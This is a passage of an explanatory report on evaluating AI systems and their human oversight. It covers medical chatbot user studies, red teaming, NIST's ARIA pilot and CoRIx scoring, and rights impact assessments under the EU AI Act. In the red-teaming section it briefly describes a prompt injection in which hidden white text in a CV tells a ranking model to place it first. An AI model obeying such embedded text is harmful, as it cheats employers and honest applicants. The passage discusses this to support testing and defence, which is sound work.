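Laux and Ruschemeier explain that evidence about a single decision is unlikely to show afterwards that automation bias caused it, because the recruiter might have made the same choice anyway. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be an experiment on each oversight arrangement, but doubt that European standards bodies will demand something so expensive for every high-risk system. A cheaper checklist of known causes is more likely. An employer might use it to decide to reduce a recruiter's workload, but wouldn't learn from it how many qualified parents the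 recruiter still misses.

### When a person does not improve on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, although they did better than people alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations tended to do well when the person was already better than the AI, presumably because such people could tell when to ignore it.

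*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used old systems, so they provide little evidence of how accurate current models are. But they show that a company can't work out how accurate a person using a model will be from separate tests of the person and the model.

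This is awkward for Article 14, but oversight can still be useful. An employer may want a person to decide because someone should answer for the decision, or because a recruiter can consider facts that are missing from the CV. Those are good reasons, but having a person decide doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

### When the user has to describe the problem

In most of these experiments, the researchers prepared the case and the participants only had to judge the advice. But members of the public who consult a chatbot have to describe the problem themselves. Many people now ask chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had done so in the past year.

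*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, tested how well people assess medical situations with help from a large language model. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of situations such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a comparison group that could use any other source, most of whom chose a search engine.

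When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users, in about 47% of cases, and chose the right course of action about as often.

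The transcripts help explain the gap. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, it often appeared among wrong ones and the user did not pick it. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

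Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper test than recruiting more than a thousand people, in which a second language model played the patient. The simulated patients got better results than the real ones and varied less, and their results poorly predicted how people did with each chatbot. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the failures either.

*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that followed the correct path through a medical flowchart in 99.1% of 37,200 simulated tests. This is useful evidence that the software works when it receives usable answers, but a frightened person may not provide them, so it is hard to know what to conclude from such a test about real use.

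Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, so the figures from Bean and colleagues could be out of date. But a developer would need another test with people to show that a newer chatbot is better, because exam scores and simulated patients did not predict the problem the first time. A simulated recruiter could still help the CV company find broken screens and confusing instructions cheaply, before it pays for the experiment with 90 real recruiters.

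### When the workplace gets in the way

Even a good experiment can leave out the conditions in which people will use the system, such as the room, the internet connection and the number of people waiting. A well-known example is the eye-screening tool that Google tried in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. The tool examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In laboratory tests on stored images, it had been about as accurate as specialists. It was also expected to save time, because patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

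For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, so some images came out too dark or blurred. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first six months.

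Rejecting a poor image is a sensible precaution, because guessing could miss a disease that threatens someone's sight. But patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some had to travel far and take a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads while other patients waited. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part in the study.

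An accuracy figure covering only the images the system accepted would not have shown any of this. The CV company could make the same mistake if its tool cannot read scanned CVs and puts them in a separate folder. To find out whether anyone opens that folder, the company would have to watch recruiters do their ordinary work. It can do part of this before launch with invented applications, though recruiters may take more care when someone is watching. Only a trial on live cases would show what they do when real people's jobs depend on it.

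### What red teaming finds

Experiments work best for measuring problems that the company already suspects. Red teaming can uncover others. People deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules, and they can adapt as they learn how it responds. A job-seeker might hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first. An employment lawyer might notice that the tool's summary of an applicant mentions maternity leave. A fixed set of test CVs will miss both problems unless its author anticipated them.

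Outsiders may also know things that a developer's staff do not. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three red-teaming exercises held in 2024, two in the United States and one led from Singapore. The first was part of a pilot of a three-level test by the US standards institute NIST. It was open to any adult US resident, and 457 people enrolled. The Singapore exercise tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. In-house teams often rely on the developer's own categories of harm, and people from the places where a system will operate may describe harm differently. The Singapore exercise also produced data for new benchmarks. Similarly, the CV company could add the hidden-text trick to its fixed tests and check every later version for it.

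The number of failures a red team finds doesn't measure how often the system will cause harm in use. In the first US exercise, participants tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as they could. If job-seekers fool the CV tool in 200 of 1,000 attempts, it doesn't follow that 20% of real applications will be fraudulent or misjudged. Most applicants will never try to fool the tool, though thousands might if a successful trick spreads online. The count also depends on the team's skill and how long it works, so a team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the system is safe.

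Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red teams attack a finished model and neglect the people and organisations around it. They trace red teaming to military war games and see its original purpose as challenging a plan's assumptions, which is most useful before anything is built. They would keep model-level red teaming but add a system-level version that runs from the first idea to the system's retirement. For the CV tool, a system-level red team might have asked at the start why the company wanted to copy managers' past decisions. That question could have prevented the bias against career breaks, so the company wouldn't have to find and remove it later.

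*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes combining red teaming with field testing (observing ordinary people as they use a system in realistic conditions) and studies that follow users over time. The process starts with the worries of people in the place where the system will operate. In the paper's school example, the worry is that teachers and pupils will leave judgments to a chatbot. Evaluators then turn this worry into behaviour they can observe, such as whether people still review the chatbot's content. *CIRCLE* acknowledges that many teams may lack the resources to do all this alone.

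The critics seem right that attacks on a model miss much of the socio-technical risk, but it is less clear that red teaming should expand to cover all of it. A narrow exercise usually gives engineers a specific failure that they can reproduce and fix, while a broad one may produce a long list of concerns that nobody has the authority to act on. Neither proposal includes evidence that it prevents more harm than narrower testing. The company would learn more about over-reliance from the experiment with 90 recruiters, because that experiment would measure how often they miss the tool's mistakes.

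## How does NIST's ARIA test work, and what did its pilot find?

If the company runs all of these tests on its CV tool, it will have error rates from the model tests, a table of recruiters' decisions and a file of tricks from the red team, but no agreed way to combine the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to build a common test that covers both a system and its users, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

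ARIA started with applications built on large language models. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST chose them because companies and public bodies may use them in so many contexts. Such applications are also hard to mark against a list of correct answers. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) argued in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that such tests cannot assess the harms a language model does. For example, a travel chatbot might give the right train times but direct a wheelchair user to a station without a lift.

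Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The pilot included the open US red-teaming exercise described above.

### Three ways of testing the same application

The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application answers questions about a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet and preferences, and in Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip. Each scenario has a guardrail, a rule about what the application may tell the user and what it must withhold. An application breaks the rule if it releases forbidden information or withholds information it should give, so a TV chatbot that refuses every question would also fail.

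NIST tested the applications at three levels. One of these, model testing, used a fixed script, usually run by one engineer. The scripts NIST (2025) published are very short. The meal planner script has eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. The travel script has five prompts about a weekend trip to Baltimore, and the TV script has three about the series *Friends*.

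Red teamers tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the travel planner to describe a landmark that doesn't exist or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

Field testers, who had no such aim, first chatted with an application about any topic they liked, then used it to look up a series, plan a meal or plan a trip of their own choosing. They could continue for as long as they wanted. This is closer to ordinary use than following a script, though testers did not have to act on their meal or travel plans.

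### Annotators and questionnaires

NIST collected two kinds of judgement on these conversations. Seven trained annotators read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations in five categories: whether the application broke its guardrail, how the conversation went, what the answers contained, how confident or persuasive they sounded, and how useful they were. Of these annotations, 964 concerned guardrails and related risks, and only 62 concerned how the conversation went.

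The testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated the answers on scales such as unhelpful to helpful, and said whether they trusted the application and would cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they took. Model testing had no questionnaire because it had no human user.

Testers' and annotators' judgements can differ. Field testers of the TV chatbot typically disagreed strongly with the statement that it had revealed spoilers, which gave it 0.0 on a risk scale from 0 to 10. Annotators who read the field-test conversations gave it 3.26 for broken guardrails. Perhaps the testers missed some spoilers, since people who haven't seen a series can't always tell that a detail gives something away. Or the chatbot may have withheld harmless information, which also breaks the guardrails. That would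 fit the middling ratings the same testers gave it for helpfulness and completeness.

Similarly, a recruiter can say whether the CV tool was quick and pleasant to use, but can't report that it hid a qualified applicant without knowing that the applicant was qualified. A good questionnaire score would therefore not replace the experiment with 90 recruiters.

### What calibration changed

Calibration means getting annotators to apply the same standard. Amironesei, in *ARIA Annotation*, a set of workshop slides, places it after the annotators have given feedback. For the question of whether an application had broken its guardrail, the answers before and after calibration look very different:

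| Did the application break its guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

All the undecided cases and many of the definite ones are gone. Among the definite answers, the share that found a broken rule fell from 29% to 18%. These totals do not show how much of the fall came from annotators changing their minds and how much from a different selection of dialogues. Either way, the 29% figure makes the applications look considerably worse than the 18% figure does.

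Because the pilot included conversations with red teamers, neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users would see a rule broken.

### How CoRIx turns judgements into a score

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Contextual robustness is a system's ability to perform well across real-world settings and user expectations. CoRIx converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The scale mixes opinions about quality with judgements about broken rules, so a score of 6.30 does not mean a 63% chance of harm.

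The result is a tree with the individual answers at the bottom and the overall score at the top. Each branch summarises the answers below it. Unlike with an ordinary index, a reader can trace a bad score down to its causes.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the rules for combining the numbers. The overall score is the highest of the three testing levels. Below that, CoRIx mostly takes the mean, with the median (the middle value) used in field testing. NIST published scores for three of the applications, each on one task:

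| Risk score, where 10 is worst | Travel | TV | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column should only be read downwards. NIST warns that comparisons across columns are not meaningful, because each column has a different application and task.

The meal planner's score is easy to rebuild. Annotators' judgements of its answers to the script produced five indicators:

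- 9.00 for basic functionality
- 7.00 for the quality of the responses
- 5.33 for broken guardrails
- 4.24 for out-of-date information
- 5.95 for another measure of usefulness

These add up to 31.52, and dividing by five gives 6.30 for model testing. In red teaming, the annotators' eight indicators average 3.74 and the questionnaire's two average 3.05. The mean of those two averages is 3.39, allowing for rounding.

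CoRIx calculates the field testing score slightly differently, by averaging a score from the annotators with one from the field testers. The annotators' seven indicators average 3.56. The field testers' own answers produced five indicators of 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, and CoRIx takes the median, 2.03. The mean of 3.56 and 2.03 gives a field testing score of 2.80. The overall score is 6.30, the highest of the three levels' scores.

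The same rules reproduce the published scores for the other two applications if the median applies only to the field testers' answers, not to the annotators' judgements of field-test conversations.

Using the median rather than the mean changes one of the results. Field testers of the TV chatbot produced indicators of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.0, which have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. If CoRIx used the mean, the chatbot's field-testing score would fall from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then be the highest-scoring level, and the overall score would be 3.55. There are reasons to prefer either method, but a developer who could choose between them after seeing the results could pick whichever gave the better score.

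Taking the maximum at the top is a more consequential choice. It stops a developer from hiding a bad result behind two good ones, which seems right for a safety test. The mean of the meal planner's three levels would be 4.16, and a reader might miss the problem in model testing. But taking the maximum also means that one level alone sets the overall score. The meal planner's field-testing score could double to 5.60 without changing the overall score, even though ARIA exists largely to find out what happens to users. And if all three scores contain random error, the highest will tend to be one that chance has pushed up.

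### Why the three levels disagree

The travel column shows 0.72 for model testing and 2.88 for red teaming. The gap remains in the average of just the five indicators that annotators used at every level, which is 0.72 for model testing, 3.04 for red teaming and 2.13 for field testing. This average leaves out red teaming's additional indicators and the testers' opinions, which could account for part of the original gap.

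For example, annotators gave the travel planner a perfect 0.0 for out-of-date information on the scripted questions, but 3.18 in red teaming and 2.81 in field testing. The script asked about one trip to a well-known part of a large city. Field testers asked about their own trips, and the application may have had less information about those. A developer who ran only the script would have concluded that the travel planner's information was up to date.

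The script produced the worst result with the meal planner, but the people who used the planner in field testing were fairly happy. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed. The model may perform badly on automated prompts sent one at a time. Or the script may be a poor imitation of how people plan meals.

The prompts make the second and third explanations look quite plausible. Several read like replies in the middle of a conversation. One begins "Ok, thanks", and another says the user was expecting some cheese in the ingredients. An application that received such a prompt without the earlier messages could hardly answer it well. Users may also have missed problems. For instance, a user without an allergy had no reason to check for nuts.

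The disagreement therefore helps to show that no single level can replace the others, but it doesn't show which one is right. If the CV tool scored badly on scripted CVs and well with recruiters, the company would have to read the cases behind both scores. It might find that some scripted CVs were in a format no employer uses, or that recruiters never noticed which candidates the tool had hidden from them.

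### What the pilot scores leave out

Each scenario is a deliberately harmless substitute for a more serious risk. According to the instructions for red teamers, TV spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, the travel planner for confident false statements, and the meal planner for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. NIST could therefore ask members of the public to attack the applications without giving anyone private data or dangerous instructions.

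It is doubtful how far the results apply to high-risk systems. The travel scenario seems the most relevant of the three, since a false statement about a train is much like one about a benefit rule, although the latter can do far more harm. The meal planner is a weak substitute for a test of bias. A user who has told the planner about an allergy can see the recipe that ignores it, whereas a parent whom the CV tool marks down has not asked for anything and never sees the score.

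In all three scenarios, the person using the system is also the one who suffers if the answer is wrong. Applicants rejected by a CV tool never use it, so ARIA's questionnaires would reach only the recruiters. The scenarios also don't include an employer who might refuse an appeal or use the tool to choose whom to make redundant. In the terms used by Weidinger and colleagues, ARIA adds human interaction to capability testing but barely covers systemic impact.

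The pilot scores also cover only validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether an application does its job and keeps doing it. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a longer-term plan to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Until NIST adds fairness, a chatbot that served one ethnic group worse than another could get the same score as one that treated both alike.

The CoRIx results are based on little evidence. Greenberg and colleagues count 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, fewer than the 508 dialogues in the whole pilot. They note that the meal planner's high model-testing scores come from small samples and pass straight up the tree to the overall score, which means a handful of answers about hamburgers and hot dogs effectively determined it.

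Some of the indicators also look odd. For superfluous content, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing and 4.69, 4.69 and 4.69 in red teaming. Applications doing different jobs are unlikely to pad their answers to almost exactly the same degree. These scores, which still count towards the averages, may reflect how NIST built or scaled the indicator more than what the applications wrote.

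CoRIx does not yet carry uncertainty through the tree either. The travel planner scored 2.88 in red teaming and 2.36 in field testing, but without a margin of error, we can't tell whether the difference is meaningful. NIST is considering methods such as bootstrapping, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. With only eight prompts in a script, it would probably vary a lot. Greenberg and colleagues rule out ranking models for this reason, so an employer could not use scores like these to choose between two CV tools, even if both had been given the same test.

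NIST also decided after the testing which questions would count towards the score. That is reasonable in a pilot, and NIST says it can build this step into the design in future. But the AI Act requires providers to define their metrics beforehand, so a company that copied the pilot's procedure would choose its questions too late. The Act also expects thresholds, and CoRIx has none. Greenberg and colleagues call a score of 2.88 low and scores of 4.29 and 6.30 moderate, but they don't name a score at which a developer should hold back a product.

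ARIA is a research programme. Its then programme lead told AFCEA, a US association for people who work in military communications and technology, that it was "not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes." A good CoRIx score would therefore not show that a product complies with any law. NIST also reportedly left a report on a related 2024 red-teaming exercise unpublished, which gives outsiders less to learn from.

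### From one test to a way of designing tests

Since the pilot, NIST has focused more on helping others design their own evaluations. Its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (2026), published on 18 September, sets out the components an organisation needs to evaluate an application in the ARIA style. A company could follow the same approach with its own scenarios, such as recruiters filling a real type of vacancy, instead of recipes and television.

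In August, NIST released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework covers all kinds of AI, from conventional statistical models to agents, which makes it a better fit than the pilot for a CV-ranker that isn't a chatbot. An assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, the parts of whatever the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes an example assessment.

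Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages. For the invented CV tool, they might look like this:

1. Articulate and organise: the company says what it needs to know, for example whether recruiters who use the tool miss qualified parents.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to count, such as the share of qualified parents who get an interview, and prepares the 40 CVs and the two groups of recruiters.
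3. Apply and measure: it runs the experiment and records the decisions.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean and what they don't cover, such as a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon.

This order makes the company decide what it needs to find out before it picks a test. If it starts with whatever benchmark is available, the result may be precise but irrelevant.

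Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, is glad that the framework has no standard list of tests, but fears that organisations will turn it into a checklist anyway. The draft also includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

For example, NIST has published the meal planner's eight prompts from the ARIA pilot, so the developer could tune the application to answer them perfectly. Its model testing score would drop from 6.30 to 0, and its overall score would drop to 3.39, the red-teaming score. The application could still give the same advice as before about every other meal.

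One defence is to keep the test data secret. NIST (2026) has launched a separate programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. But the programme measures how well models perform, so it doesn't measure how people use them. Field testing is already partly protected, because developers cannot know in advance which dinners 19 participants will want.

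Marks plays down a drawback of the flexible approach. If every company designs its own assessment, each can choose tests that suit its product, and two sellers of CV tools may give an employer reports that can't be compared. Marks suggests that buyers ask what a vendor was trying to learn, why it chose its measurements, what limited the results and what it did not test. A large employer with specialist staff could press a vendor on those points, but a small firm hiring one office manager probably could not.

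## How are effects on rights and communities assessed before launch?

Suppose one of the 50 employers is a city council that receives 2,000 applications a year, and the CV tool wrongly marks down 40 qualified applicants because they took a career break. If the council's recruiters behave like those in the invented experiment, they will interview 16 of the 40, compared with 30 without the tool. The tests therefore predict that 14 parents a year will lose an interview, but they can't determine whether the council should accept that loss.

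An impact assessment is a structured way to make that judgement before launch. The council works out who the 14 are likely to be (probably mostly women) and which of their rights are at stake. If it is the largest employer in town, it also has to consider how local families are affected when carers struggle to get back into work. It then considers how badly losing an interview would hurt each person and whether anyone could put it right.

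In hiring, remedies often come too late. An employer may fill a vacancy within weeks, so a complaints procedure that takes three months can offer little more than an apology. The council wouldn't learn from an error rate whether a remedy would reach applicants before someone else gets the job.

### Who must do an assessment under the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, in all Annex III areas except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

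The council must therefore do an assessment, but a supermarket that buys the same tool to fill a similar office job need not. If ten of the 50 employers are public bodies, the other 40 can rank applicants without one. This difference is hard to justify by the risk to applicants, because a parent who misses out on an interview loses as much at the supermarket as at the council.

The council's assessment must contain six things:

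- how it will use the tool in its own hiring process
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how staff will oversee the tool
- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure

The last item covers the missing appeal, which a provider's own tests are likely to leave out. The fourth item depends heavily on what the provider tells the council. If the provider reports only that recruiters using the tool were right 80% of the time, the council cannot work out that 14 parents will lose an interview.

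The council must send its results, on an official template, to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The council does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the tool. It must update the assessment if the facts change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The provider could therefore write a single assessment for all its public customers, but it wouldn't know the conditions in which each customer uses the tool, such as whether a recruiter has only one afternoon to review 300 applications.

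### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change the list of deployers or the six required contents of the rights assessment. It delayed the duty to 2 December 2027 and changed how the assessment fits with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The original Article 27 treated the rights assessment as a complement to the data protection assessment. Under the amended article, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment.

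This avoids duplication, but it could also carry over old gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises researchers who apply for EU funding. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note, which is not official EU guidance, warns that assessing every right through data protection categories obscures the reasons for accepting a risk to other rights. A council could store job applicants' CVs securely, delete them on time and still discriminate against parents.

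The new law allows deployers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias. The council could use this to check whether the tool harms a particular ethnic group, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The law doesn't require this check, but the council would have to protect the data and delete it afterwards if it did one.

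The official template is still a draft. The European Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from FRA, the EU's rights agency, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026. The template's questions follow the six items, and an explanatory notice covers matters such as who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

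### Three ways to turn a judgement into a decision

Article 27 specifies what an assessment must contain, but not how to decide whether a risk is serious. Organisations can use an existing method to decide that.

*HUDERIA* is a method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted the methodology in November 2024 as guidance with no legal force. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology* lists four elements: an analysis of the context, engagement with the people concerned, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. For the context analysis, users can draw on COBRA, a set of materials for mapping a system's setting, design and deployment. The member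 governments' representatives took note of COBRA in February 2026.

For each possible harm, assessors consider how grave it would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. The council's answers for the CV tool might look like this:

| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Reversible? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down parents for career breaks | Serious, because it is discrimination | About 14 lose an interview each year | Only until the council fills the post | Very high, since the tests found it |
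| The same parents lose out at other employers that use the tool | Very serious, because they may be out of work for months | Unknown | Hardly, because no employer sees the whole pattern | Unknown |
| Rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them | Moderate, but it stops them from contesting any other harm | Nearly everyone the council rejects | Yes, for future applicants | Certain under the present procedure |

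The council decides what to do about each row separately instead of adding them up. It could insist that the company remove the penalty for career breaks and repeat the tests, and have a recruiter read every CV with a career break until then. It could rewrite the rejection email to mention the software and name a person to contact, and leave the post open for ten days so that a complaint can still change the result. The second row is harder because the council can't control what other employers do. It might ask the company how many local employers use the tool, and buy another product if most do.

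Writing "unknown" in that second row keeps it visible to whoever signs the contract. An assessor focused on measurement could easily have dropped the row for lack of data.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is closer to an office procedure. It offers guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so both the company and the council could follow it. The organisation decides when to run an assessment, who does it, which uses count as sensitive and who must approve the result. It then documents the system, its data, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse.

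The standard lets each organisation set its own scale and thresholds and choose who approves the system. Two employers could both follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the CV tool, although each would need a named person to agree to the risk.

Federal departments in Canada must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with fixed scoring rules, before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. Answers about risk add points to a raw impact score, and answers about safeguards add points to a mitigation score. If a department gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV above that.

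Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets different duties for each level. The system may decide by itself at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use the CV tool and gets a raw score of 58%, which is level III. It stays at level III with 79% of the mitigation points, but with 80% its score falls to 0.85 × 58% = 49.3%, which is level II. One more safeguard on the form, perhaps better records of where the data came from, could therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision, even though better records would not help a parent the tool has marked down.

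Any scoring system with cut-offs will produce some results like this. But departments know in advance what they must do at each score, and a manager can't decide that a level III system needs no extra care. HUDERIA seems better for finding out what could go wrong with the CV tool, while the Canadian form is better for making sure that action follows.

### Asking the people affected

Assessors who have never been rejected by software may overlook things that matter to people who have. HUDERIA therefore makes stakeholder engagement one of its four elements. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* describes consultation under Article 27 as a recommendation, and suggests including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and possibly civil society organisations. The law firm also notes that the European Parliament's June 2023 version would have required more from deployers, including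 detailed plans for reducing harm and an account of the risks to marginalised people.

Organisations that want to go further can use existing guides and templates. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through a five-phase assessment. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is a 64-page form that combines the rights assessment with the data protection assessment and has a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the system uses.

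The council could show the application form, a sample ranking and the rejection email to a dozen people who have returned to work after caring for children or relatives, along with a trade union and a disability group. They might point out that the form has nowhere to explain a gap in employment, or that few applicants will complain to an employer they hope to apply to again. The council could act on both points at little cost if it asks before it signs the contract, but if it waits until a week before launch, it will probably only be able to change the email.

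Finding people who can speak for job applicants is also difficult. Applicants don't form an organized group with a spokesperson, and people the tool rejected at other employers may not know that it did. A union mostly represents people who already have jobs. A dozen volunteers can reveal a problem, but they can't show how common it is or consent to a risk on behalf of the 2,000 people who will apply.

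There is much more advice to consult people than evidence that consultation changes designs. Organisations can consult people and proceed despite their objections, as Amsterdam did with the trial of its welfare model, which a council representing benefit recipients objected to. To show that consultation changed a design, an organisation would have to record the design beforehand, list what people asked for, and publish what it changed and which requests it refused.

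### Can anyone check the assessors?

All three methods leave most of the judgement to the organisation that wants to use or sell the system. Article 27 does the same, although the council's results at least go to an outside authority. The council wants to fill its vacancies faster, and may already have paid for the tool by the time it assesses the risks. An official who rates a harm as very serious creates work for colleagues and may embarrass whoever chose the supplier.

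Scores can also hide disagreements about values. If assessors rate the risk to each of three rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), a system rated 1, 1 and 4 has the same average as one rated 2, 2 and 2. Someone who cares most about the worst harm would consider the first system much riskier.

The method in Mantelero's 2026 note does not produce a numerical score. According to Rijo, assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed, the gravity of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it, and they don't average across rights. In *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, Rijo (2026) reports that Catalonia's data protection authority released free software in October 2026 that also rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

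Rating a harm in words can hide a value judgement, just as scoring it with numbers can. Two honest assessors may disagree on whether 14 lost interviews are a "medium" or a "high" harm, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act has no numeric threshold for bias that would settle it.

Some critics object to assessing effects on rights at all, because rights are not quantities to be traded. They seem right that saving recruiters 1,000 hours and giving most applicants a faster answer wouldn't cancel out discrimination against the 14 parents, which is a good reason to keep each right on its own row. But refusing to assess the harm wouldn't protect the parents. European law also allows limits on many rights if they are necessary and proportionate, and an employer can't judge that without considering how serious the harm is and whether a less harmful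 tool would do.

Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. They also stress that disadvantages overlap. A mother with a disability may have one gap in her CV for childcare and another for medical treatment, and an assessor who considers parents and disabled people separately could miss how far the two gaps together lower her in a hiring system's ranking.

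Defenders of impact assessment can reply that others can challenge a documented judgement. If the council has written that complaints can fully reverse the harm, a union can point out that the job will be gone by the time a complaint is resolved. Without the document, the union would have to guess what the council had considered.

The reply works only if critics can obtain the document. Canadian departments must publish their completed assessments, but Article 27 requires deployers only to notify the authority, so the council could comply without showing applicants its reasoning. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. An equality body could make such a request on behalf of applicants if it had reason to suspect the council's tool.

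### What completed assessments show

No deployer has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so the closest evidence comes from data protection assessments, which are already supposed to cover risks to people's other rights. Mantelero's note draws on an analysis of how organisations carry out these assessments and concludes that they pay little attention to rights other than data protection. In the interviews described earlier, FRA found much the same among organisations that build or use AI.

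Neither finding shows how people will fill in a form that asks about each group and each risk directly. Such a form may well prompt assessors to think about discrimination or access to work, but it won't necessarily make them change the system. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare the system before and after the assessment.

The Commission will soon collect some evidence of its own by having deployers try the draft template on one of their systems. It invited them to volunteer by 4 December 2026 and, if too many did, planned to choose a balanced mix of uses, sizes and countries. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template.

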